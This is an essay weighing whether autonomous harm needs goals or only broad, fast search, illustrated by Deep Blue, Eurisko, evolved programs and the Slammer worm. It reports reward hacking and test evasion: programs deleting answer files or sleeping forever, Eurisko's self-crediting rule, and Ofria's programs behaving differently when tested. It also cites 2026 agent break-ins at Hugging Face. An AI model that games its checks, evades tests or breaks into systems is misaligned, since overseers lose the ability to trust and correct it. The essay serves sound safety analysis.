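# Whether dangerous autonomous behavior requires goal-directedness or only broad, fast search

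## The argument that systems without real intelligence cannot be dangerous

AI safety researchers disagree about what makes a computer system dangerous when nobody directs its individual steps. Some think a system can do serious damage by itself only if it pursues a goal and works around obstacles. On this view, a system without goals of its own is a tool, and whoever built or used it is at fault for its accidents. Others think goals matter much less than how many things a system tries and what it can affect. They argue that a program trying very many things very fast on real networks, accounts or markets can do the same damage without any meaningful goal.

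The dispute began to matter in practice once companies started running language models as agents. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions without a person approving each one. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and commentators disagreed about whether the agents were pursuing anything like a goal of their own.

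### The premises and their proponents

Laid out in full, the skeptical argument has four lines:

1. To act dangerously on its own, a system needs aims of its own.
2. Such aims need real intelligence: a model of the world, the ability to plan, and memory that lasts.
3. Present AI systems lack real intelligence.
4. So present AI systems pose no danger when left to act alone.

This is a reconstruction. The parts come from several people, who mean different things by them and mostly stop short of the last line.

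Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the third. He won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs the startup AMI Labs. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that language models were not as smart as a house cat. He said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, TechSpot reported. The remark is now dated, and it was narrow even then. LeCun was asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and his answer did not rule out every kind of harm a program can do.

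LeCun's statements from 2026 make that clearer. In an April lecture, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarizes, he complained that almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions, and said that acting this way "might be dangerous". Here the missing world model is a reason to worry, which is nearly the reverse of line 4. By October he was dismissing the fear of extinction entirely, and he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with agents. He told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the trouble was leaky sandboxes, the computing environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. Later that month in Seoul he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity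 and that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Together, these statements dismiss an AI takeover and blame the incidents on bad engineering, but they don't rule out an obedient agent doing damage in a leaky sandbox.

The fullest case that machines have no aims of their own comes from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the living cell, which continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. Staying alive is the cell's goal because of how it works, not because anyone gave it that goal. Jaeger grants that a program can have purposes, and even some freedom to choose among tasks, but argues that those purposes always come from a programmer or user. A program also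 has nothing at stake, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs.

Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots and agents, drawing on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. What a language model writes has no bearing on whether the model continues to exist. Di Paolo contrasts this with an imaginary robot that loses any skill it stops practicing and overheats when it practices too much. Such a robot would have a stake in everything it did, and might well ask to postpone a task it was given. Gefter uses this contrast to dispute Geoffrey Hinton's argument that self-preservation could arise in an AI system as a subgoal, a step toward whatever else the system is doing. She thinks his argument fails because, on Di Paolo's account, self-preservation has to be the core goal.

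It is not obvious that a system needs real intelligence to be dangerous. An operator who tries to switch a system off faces much the same problem whether it resists because it "cares" about existing or because staying on is a step in a task somebody gave it. Gefter herself allows an exception: she sees no reason to fear that AIs will trick people to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception is large, because people use AI systems by telling them to do things.

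Jaeger's biology is also hard to reconcile with line 2. His standard example of a system with goals is a bacterium swimming toward food, and he insists that this requires no cognition or intention. So on his account, aims require a self-maintaining body but not planning in any ordinary sense. He and LeCun are both skeptical of today's machines, but their reasons do not support each other. LeCun objects that these machines lack world models, which his company is trying to build. If it succeeds, Jaeger would still say that the result has no aims.

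The classic fear about AI is of a machine so single-minded that it pursues a harmless request to a ruinous end. Ken Archer, a philosopher who works at Microsoft, argues in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay with Nobel Suhendra, that this fear is contradictory, because a truly general intelligence would notice that the instruction had become absurd and question it. Chess engines never do this, because their goal is fixed and every position they meet is already a legal one. The essay calls language models "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the context has begun. On this reading, the incidents with agents show the limits of AI's generality, and calling them rogue is a mistake. That may be right as a point about words, but a system that cannot question an absurd instruction will keep following it, and Archer and Suhendra concede in their subtitle that AIs "still pose risks".

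People who make this argument often also make a separate claim, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct because animals without one left fewer descendants. AI systems never went through that process, so in them intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported that LeCun later wrote, while still at Meta, that AI would surpass people in every domain but remain subordinate, like a brilliant employee with no interest in running the firm. The claim is meant to hold for superhuman systems as well as present ones.

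The usual reply is that a system needs no drive for power, only a goal that more power would help it achieve. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) presents both this reply and a limit on it. A system that always took the action that best advanced its goal would have reason to control anything that gave it leverage. But calculating the best action every time is intractable, so all real systems, including people, fall short of this standard, and a system can be inclined toward an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. How far short present agents fall has to be determined by observing them.

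### Why grant that present systems lack intelligence

Line 3 is harder to defend than it was in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Its report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and that they are getting harder to measure. The trend is more certain than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon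 trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Seoul, LeCun made a matching exception for mathematics and software when he described current AI as replaying what humanity already knows. The exception for software is important to anyone worried about break-ins.

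No incident will settle whether a system's planning is "real". A critic of the skeptical argument could say that nothing finishes a long programming task without planning, but a skeptic can always answer that the system only imitated planning.

It is more useful to accept line 3 in full and check whether the conclusion follows. The conclusion then depends on line 1, the premise that danger requires aims. Simple old programs are better evidence on that premise than the newest models, because nobody thinks a computer worm has a model of the world or ambitions of its own. If such a program does great damage with no one directing it, then a lack of real intelligence does not guarantee safety, whatever is true of language models. But if the damage always ends as soon as someone closes the security hole the program came through, much of the skeptics' argument still holds.

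### Terms

Three examples are enough to introduce the vocabulary: a thermostat, a chess program and a burglar.

**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which we can best predict a system's behavior by assuming that it steers toward one outcome and changes route when blocked. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Researchers have proposed formal measures, but the informal definition is often enough. Grace describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at the low end. The thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but if you cut the wire to the boiler, it keeps closing its switch to no effect. Further along, Grace imagines a thermostat that also operates the windows, and at the far end one that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to control the room's temperature.

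Grace also describes a machine that reliably tidies a house using an enormous number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". Nothing in it searches for ways to get a house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find a new way when the usual one fails, even though it looks purposeful in ordinary conditions. Success when nothing goes wrong is therefore poor evidence of goal-directedness, and the best evidence is how a system responds to obstacles.

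A **supplied aim** is a purpose that people wrote into a system or gave it as a task. The thermostat's target of 20 degrees and the chess program's goal of checkmate are both supplied aims. A burglar who steals for himself has formed his own aim, while one who steals to order for a dealer has a supplied aim. The difference matters a good deal for blame, but the householder loses the same silver in both cases.

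**Search** means producing candidate actions or designs, testing them, and using those that pass. A chess program lists possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score. A thermostat does not search. **Breadth** is the number of different candidates a search tries, one after another or in parallel. A chess program may try millions of positions, while a burglar looking for a way into a house tries perhaps three windows.

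**Retention** means keeping partial successes so that later attempts build on them. For example, a burglar who climbs the garden wall and finds the back door locked does not go back to the street.

**Access** is what a system can read, change or set off outside itself, such as files, passwords, networks or markets. The best chess program can outplay every human but affects only the board, while even a mediocre burglar can break into a house with a crowbar. **Speed** is relative to how quickly people could notice and intervene. A ten-minute burglary is fast if the police take fifteen minutes to arrive, but slow if they take five.

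**Persistence** means continuing to look for other ways to the same end after one fails. It is easy to confuse with breadth. A thief who walks down a street trying every car door has breadth. If a car is locked, he moves on to the next, because he does not care which one he robs. A thief who wants one particular painting, and who tries the door, then the skylight, then bribing the guard, has persistence. Locking a car is enough to protect it from the first thief, but the museum has to block every route the second might try.

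### Three sizes of danger

"Dangerous" covers events of very different sizes, and the skeptical argument is much better at some than at others.

The smallest danger is a single accident, which requires only that a program with access to something valuable take one destructive action, such as emptying an account or erasing a company's files. The event then ends, though the loss may be permanent. A larger danger is an intrusion that spreads, where the program uses each machine it enters to enter others. This requires a way in that works on many machines, and the program must spread faster than people can repair them. The largest danger is harm that continues even as defenders disconnect machines, change passwords and fix the flaw. It is hard to see how that could happen unless something keeps finding new routes as people close the old ones, which comes very close to the definition of goal-directedness.

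Most skeptics are talking about the largest accidents. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and teaches at Stanford, calls the idea that machines will rise up and eliminate humanity nonsense. Yet in an interview with Claire Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), he limits his reassurance to chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but cannot bite. He considers agents another matter and counts cybersecurity among his real worries. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher whom Gefter consulted, warns that systems with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". She thus accepts that a system without any aim could cause an accident of the smallest size. Zador and LeCun also acknowledge risks, including failures in life-critical applications and use by "bad actors".

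Jaeger, too, wants people to attend to the harms of narrow AI. But he doubts that an autonomous system could escape human control, partly because he expected algorithms to work only with symbols and to affect the world only through people. An agent that holds a company's passwords and can run commands on its servers does not need a human intermediary, whether or not it has agency in the biological sense.

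These writers defend a narrower conclusion than line 4. They deny that present systems will, of their own accord, take power from people who resist. Someone who gives an agent access to a production server because it lacks real intelligence is relying on a stronger claim than these writers make.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The rival view rests on a simple piece of probability. Suppose each try has a chance p of success, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

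1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 in 10,000, a single try is close to hopeless. Repetition changes that:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

Making 50,000 tries takes about five weeks at one try a minute, and somebody will probably notice in that time. It takes 50 seconds at a thousand tries a second.

When p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success in n tries depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so more tries can make up for less skill. An expert whose tries succeed 1 time in 100 needs about 460 of them to reach a 99% chance of success. A novice whose tries succeed 1 time in 10,000 needs about 46,000, but will take the same amount of time if they work a hundred times faster. Intelligence, in this model, is one way of raising p, and a defender who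 looks only at the quality of each try overlooks the effect of the number of tries.

Skeptics can fairly insist on the formula's conditions. If a search never produces the action that would work, p is zero and no number of tries helps. Tries that are all alike are not independent, so trying the same wrong key in a lock ten thousand times amounts to one try. Defenders can also cap n. A four-digit bank code has 10,000 possibilities, and if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong entries, a thief who guesses has a 0.03% chance of getting in. Without the cap, a thief who crosses off each failed code is certain to get in within 10,000 tries.

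Serious break-ins usually take several steps, and blind repetition can take far too long to complete them. A burglar who picks keys at random might face ten locked doors in a row, each of which opens to one key in a hundred. If any wrong key sends him back to the street and locks every door again, he needs ten correct picks in a row, and the chance of that is (1/100)^10, or 1 in 10^20. He will need 10^20 attempts on average, which would take roughly 3,200 years at a billion attempts a second.

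If doors stay open once opened, the burglar needs 100 picks per door on average, or about 1,000 for all ten. The burglar is no cleverer than before, but needs fewer picks because no door has to be opened twice. This requires only some sign that a door has opened and something to hold it open.

A system doesn't need lasting memory of its own to build on earlier steps, because its surroundings can preserve the results. A door that a burglar has opened stays open, a stolen password still works the next morning, and a file stays on the disk where a program put it. This weakens the premise that dangerous action needs lasting memory. Skeptics have a good answer, though. Many chains of steps give no sign of progress until the last one succeeds, and for those the hopeless figure of 10^20 still applies. A searcher that can tell which half-finished attempts are promising then has an enormous advantage,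 and that ability is much of what people mean by having a model of the world.

Because breadth, speed, access and retention can each make up for a lack of skill, the size of the damage reveals little about whether a system had a goal. Great damage from a system that never changed route counts against the premise that danger needs aims. Great damage from one that kept finding new routes suggests that goal-directedness contributed, and it then matters whether the aim was supplied. Five questions separate these contributions in any particular case:

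1. What produced the candidate actions?
2. What tested them, and what kept the ones that passed?
3. What could the system read, change or set off outside itself?
4. How fast was it compared with the people able to stop it?
5. When something blocked it, did it change route toward the same end?

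## Deep Blue, Eurisko and evolved programs: search inside a closed world

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. *Higher Games*, a philosopher's 2007 article in MIT Technology Review, describes an earlier argument, much like the skeptics', that no computer would ever be world champion because playing at that level took brilliant thinking and computers could not think.

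### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue's search through moves and replies is called a tree search because each position branches into many more. At the ends of the branches, the machine applied an evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a numerical score. The score depends mostly on the pieces each side has left, and less on factors such as how exposed the king is. The machine's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, built about 8,000 features into the function.

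The opponent also chooses moves, so the program scores each of its own moves by the result of the opponent's best reply. Suppose move A wins a queen, worth nine pawns, if the opponent blunders, but loses a rook, worth five, if the opponent replies well. Move B wins one pawn whatever the reply. The program scores A at −5 and B at +1, and plays B. Scoring this way also shortens the search, because once the program has scored B at +1, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that loses the rook, without looking at any other replies.

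That saving matters even on a very fast machine. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so a search eight moves deep, four for each side, leads to 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than three hours to examine them all. If the program tries the strongest moves first, it can skip all but about 3 million and finish in a fraction of a second.

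Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with a human player's two. An essay in the Washington Examiner put the machine's rate at 36 billion outcomes in three minutes and called the method brute force rather than artificial intelligence. Deep Blue searched 100 million times as many positions a second as Kasparov but won by only one point, because his judgment about which positions to examine nearly made up for the difference in speed.

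Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within a decade, and he expected it to do so through selectivity. By 1996 he conceded that brute force had closed the gap, The Spokesman-Review reported. He still thought that Deep Blue's mixture of brute force and selectivity resembled a person's, though in different proportions.

The philosopher John Searle thought that Deep Blue did not understand chess. ImperialViolet (2002), a blog, quotes his thought experiment, in which a man who has never learned chess sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols that represent chess positions, though he doesn't know this, and he looks up in a book which symbols to pass back. With a good enough book he will beat strong players and still know nothing about chess. ImperialViolet replies with the example of a child who plays a first game with the rule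 book open. The child also looks up what is legal, judges the options and moves, and ImperialViolet asks at what point the child starts to really play.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described people rushing after the match to assure everyone that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent. In the *New York Times* version of the article, he compared them to someone who says an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

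Even if Searle is right that Deep Blue did not understand chess, the result of its match against Kasparov stands. A strong move was just as hard for Kasparov to answer whether or not the machine understood the game. Its lack of understanding would have helped him only where it led to weak moves, and deep search made those rare. A system's lack of understanding is therefore a poor reason to expect it to fail at a task, unless someone can name the mistakes that will result.

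Deep Blue was also quite goal-directed, at least on the board. If Kasparov blocked one plan, it searched from the new position and found another, and the best way to predict the game was to assume that it was steering toward a win. Off the board, it would have done nothing if someone had reached for the power switch, because its search tree contained only legal chess moves. It couldn't touch the pieces either, so a member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and made the machine's moves by hand. Deep Blue had breadth, speed and persistence, and it was harmless because it had almost no access to the outside world.

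### Eurisko's fleets and its self-crediting rule

Douglas Lenat began work on the program Eurisko in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. It searched far less widely than Deep Blue but kept much more of what it found. *EURISKO* describes the program's collection of records with labeled slots. The record for a weapon in a war game, for example, held its range and a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, had records of the same kind, so a heuristic that could modify weapons could also modify other heuristics.

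One of Eurisko's heuristics recommended generalizing any operation with a long record of success. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12, making a looser version by changing an AND in H12's conditions to an OR. The new version passed a quick relevance check much more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed the new heuristics only some of the time, tracked their results, and kept the rule against changing AND to OR permanently.

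Lenat's most famous test of Eurisko was a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 settings and roughly ten values per setting, which allows about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. Eurisko fought some 10,000 simulated battles (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*), whereas Deep Blue later searched 10,000 chess positions every 50 microseconds.

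Eurisko needed so few battles because it learned from each one. It began with about 20 large ships and changed them at random. After a battle it compared the two fleets, proposed several general rules that would have favored the winner, and checked those rules against earlier battles. The rules that passed then limited which changes it tried next. It found that more ships were better than fewer, and that heavy armor was better than agility.

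Eurisko's 1981 tournament fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most human entrants brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange and destroyed only five, but after four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

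Some of Eurisko's best ideas were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could still fight at full strength. After a lifeboat in one simulation survived many rounds without the rest of its fleet, the program also kept a tiny, agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it started with few assumptions about what a good fleet should look like. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armor. Johnson reported that the organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and that he withdrew.

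Eurisko's tournament victories are weak evidence about what a search does when nobody steers it, because Lenat intervened regularly. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the program's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Some later readers suspect that he won the tournaments himself, using the program as a calculating aid.

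Eurisko's failures are better evidence, because Lenat certainly wasn't steering toward those. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, close to the maximum, and he could not see why. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating even though it had contributed nothing. The program had produced a rule that wrote a name in a certain slot, and the rating system rewarded rules whose names appeared there, so H59 needed no wish for credit. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to stop because the heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He finally had to put a small amount of code where they could not change it.

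Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By chance, Eurisko applied this heuristic to the heuristic itself early on, deleting it before it could do much harm. A system with any concern for its own survival would be unlikely to do this. Eurisko could still do damage inside its own machine. When Lenat let it explore Lisp, the language it ran in, it found how to overwrite basic symbols the running system depended on. This destroyed its environment, and Lenat found it hard to prevent once the program had the ability.

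Lenat also reported results that count against the case for breadth. Random changes to large pieces of ordinary code nearly always broke them. In a simulation of competing animals, mutation guided by heuristics made progress quickly, while random mutation made almost none.

### Evolutionary search and the early history of reward hacking

An evolutionary search program copies a set of candidate designs, usually with small random changes, then scores each copy and keeps the best as parents of the next generation. A researcher who wants a walking robot might score each candidate on how far it gets before it falls. A candidate doesn't need any representation of the score. Small improvements accumulate over many generations because selection retains them. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which finds flaws in software, also varies its test inputs and keeps the promising ones.

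Reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend, is now a familiar problem with language-model agents, but researchers who evolved programs ran into it decades earlier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve interesting ways to crawl or walk. Instead he got tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops a plane on an aircraft carrier. The top-scoring controllers applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

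A stranger case happened in real hardware. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He wanted to build it without capacitors, the usual timing component, so his search rearranged the connections among ten transistors on a board of electronic switches. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the scoring rule. If a circuit's output frequency was above 60 cycles a second, its score was

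a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two thousandths of a second. The last factor is largest when the frequency matches the target, and the ratio is largest when all the readings are the same. At 60 cycles or below, the circuit scored only a.

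Transistors almost never begin to oscillate by chance, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. With this added reward, 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from the computers in the laboratory. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and the signals held steady just long enough to earn a good score. Selection kept any circuit that produced a strong, steady output, so a circuit could become a radio without having that as a goal.

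Layzell thought the search had only ten transistors and some switches to work with, but it could also use the radio waves in the room. Some of his successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They could not recover, because a finished circuit cannot rearrange itself. Any persistence in the experiment came from the search, so it ended when the search ended.

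GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, evolves altered versions of the faulty code and scores each by how many tests it passes. Researchers once gave it a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. When another project limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Other experiments scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave every program in the population a perfect score. The deletion is hard to explain by motive, since it gave the program that did it no advantage over its rivals. It is also an early case of a search destroying real files that people wanted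 to keep.

The tic-tac-toe player came from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a contest to get five in a row on an infinite board, and one student evolved neural networks, scoring them by their wins. The way the networks encoded moves let them choose extremely distant squares. Networks that opened with such a move often won because their opponents tried to expand their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Selection favored the move because it won games, so it could evolve without the networks having any information about their opponents' memory.

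The network could only name a square, but its moves broke the programs that received them. Deep Blue's legal moves went to a person at a board with 64 squares, who could handle any of them. Limiting a system's outputs keeps people safe only if whatever receives them can handle every output the limit allows.

### Selection effects and supplied aims

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result "greatest hits", so the collection can't show how often searches go wrong. GenProg often repaired programs properly, and half of Layzell's runs gave him what he wanted. The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. Still, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that a system needs aims of its own to defeat its designers' intentions. Estimating how likely a particular search is to do so would also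 require counts of ordinary runs.

The other objection is that the score was itself an aim, because people told these programs to maximize it and they did. This is true, so none of the scored searches is an example of a system with no aim at all. It also fits LeCun's view that the agents in the 2026 incidents did what people had asked. But according to the skeptical argument, danger requires a system to have aims of its own, and here a supplied aim was enough. Nobody asked the programs to delete files or crash opponents. The search found these ways to raise the score, and the designers would have forbidden them if they had thought of them.

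An experiment by Charles Ofria is harder to explain by pointing to the score. He worked with small self-copying programs in a simulated world, where a program that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied itself faster. To stop the copying rates from improving, he had the system test every mutant in isolation and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal world. The programs evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

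Ofria had built a world that rewarded speed, so the pressure toward faster copying came partly from him. But he was now trying to prevent it, and twice the population evolved a way around the obstacle. No individual program planned this. Mutations were random, his test deleted some of the mutants, and the ones that passed multiplied. Variation and selection can therefore produce something much like persistence, as long as the search keeps running and some mutants can get past the obstacle.

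Ofria could also take as long as he liked to find the gap. His programs ran in a simulation he could pause, and they could not copy themselves onto anyone else's computer while he thought about the next test.

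## The Slammer worm and Knight Capital: speed and access without a goal

A computer worm is a program that copies itself across a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began spreading on January 25, 2003. It entered computers running Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but most owners had not installed the fix. Unlike Ofria's self-copying programs, Slammer ran on tens of thousands of other people's machines, and nobody could pause it.

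### One packet and a random number generator

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) analyzed the worm's code and measured its spread. The program was 376 bytes long, a little more than two text messages. With the addressing information that all internet messages carry, it came to 404 bytes and fit in one packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was about 4,000 bytes.

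Once running on a machine, Slammer took a starting number from the machine's clock. A short formula turned that number into a random-looking one. The worm treated the result as an internet address, sent a copy of itself there, and put the result back into the formula to get the next address. It repeated this until somebody switched the machine off. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, lists the whole program in about eight short lines.

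Slammer did not keep a list of the addresses it had tried. It also did not wait for replies, so a copy had no information about whether its last packet had reached a vulnerable server, a printer or an unused address. Its targeting did not improve as it sent more packets, whereas Eurisko learned from every simulated battle.

The worm's spread barely counts as a search. The formula generated candidate addresses, and sending a packet to each one tested whether the machine there had the flaw. Successes were retained because infected machines stayed infected and began sending packets too.

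The worm's author also made mistakes in the formula, so each copy repeatedly cycled through addresses that covered only part of the internet. This did little to slow the worm, because copies on different machines started from different numbers and together covered the internet.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that the first version of the Code Red worm never infected many machines, because its copies all started from the same numbers and so worked through the same sequences of addresses. A second version corrected that fault and infected more than 359,000 machines on July 19, 2001. Its code was otherwise nearly the same, and it used the same flaw in the same web servers, but it infected far more machines because its copies tried different addresses.

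Slammer and the corrected Code Red both chose addresses at random, but Slammer spread faster because it did not wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, which limited it to about six addresses a second. Slammer could send packets as fast as the infected machine's network connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, the average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second, and the fastest copy that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000. The number of machines infected with Code Red had doubled about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

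### The growth model

Staniford and colleagues had published a model of this kind of spread the year before, based on Code Red. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the proportion of them infected by time t. Let K be the number of new machines one infected machine can infect per second at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean.

At time t there are N × a infected machines. Each of them finds vulnerable machines at the rate K, but a proportion a of those already have the worm, so only K × (1 − a) are new. In a short interval dt, the number of new infections is therefore

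N da = (N a) × K (1 − a) dt.

Dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a),

which is the logistic equation, long familiar from the study of epidemics. Its solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Early on, a is close to zero and the factor (1 − a) hardly matters, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / K seconds. Later, most packets that reach a vulnerable machine reach one that already has the worm, and growth tails off. The model assumes that N stays fixed, that no one cleans an infected machine, and that K is the same for every machine at all times.

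K follows from the scanning rate. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines, a packet sent to a random address has a chance of N / 2^32 of reaching one. A copy that sends s packets a second therefore has

K = s × N / 2^32.

Moore and colleagues estimated that Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. With N at 75,000, each packet had about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine, much worse than the novice's odds in the earlier arithmetic. But at 4,000 packets a second, a copy took about 14 seconds on average to reach one. This makes K about 0.070 per second and the doubling time about 9.9 seconds.

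The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a K of about 0.082, which is close to the calculated value but higher. This is expected, because 75,000 is a minimum for the number of vulnerable machines. With about 88,000, the formula gives 8.5 seconds.

If the worm starts on one machine out of 75,000 and K is 0.082, the model gives 133 infected machines after one minute, about 14,400 after two and about 72,700 after three. The infected share passes 90% at roughly two minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm fell behind the model's predictions but still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

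The worm fell behind the model because the network filled up. At two minutes, the model's 14,400 copies would together send about 57 million packets a second. This is close to the worm's actual peak, which Moore and colleagues put at just over 55 million a second, about three minutes after it began. For the worm to keep up with the model for another minute, the internet would have had to carry 290 million a second. Infected machines at the same site usually shared one internet connection, so a second machine mostly took capacity from the first. Some networks collapsed under the load, which cut off the copies inside them. K, which the model assumed was constant, was therefore falling, and this slowed the worm well before it ran short of machines to infect.

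Defenders caused none of the worm's slowdown. Weaver and colleagues estimated that defenders had 30 seconds to a minute to respond, but many sites took most of an hour to begin blocking the worm's packets.

### What the traffic broke

Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. Some news reports put the total in the hundreds of thousands. The worm carried no instructions to delete, steal or alter anything, and nearly all the harm came from the volume of traffic it sent.

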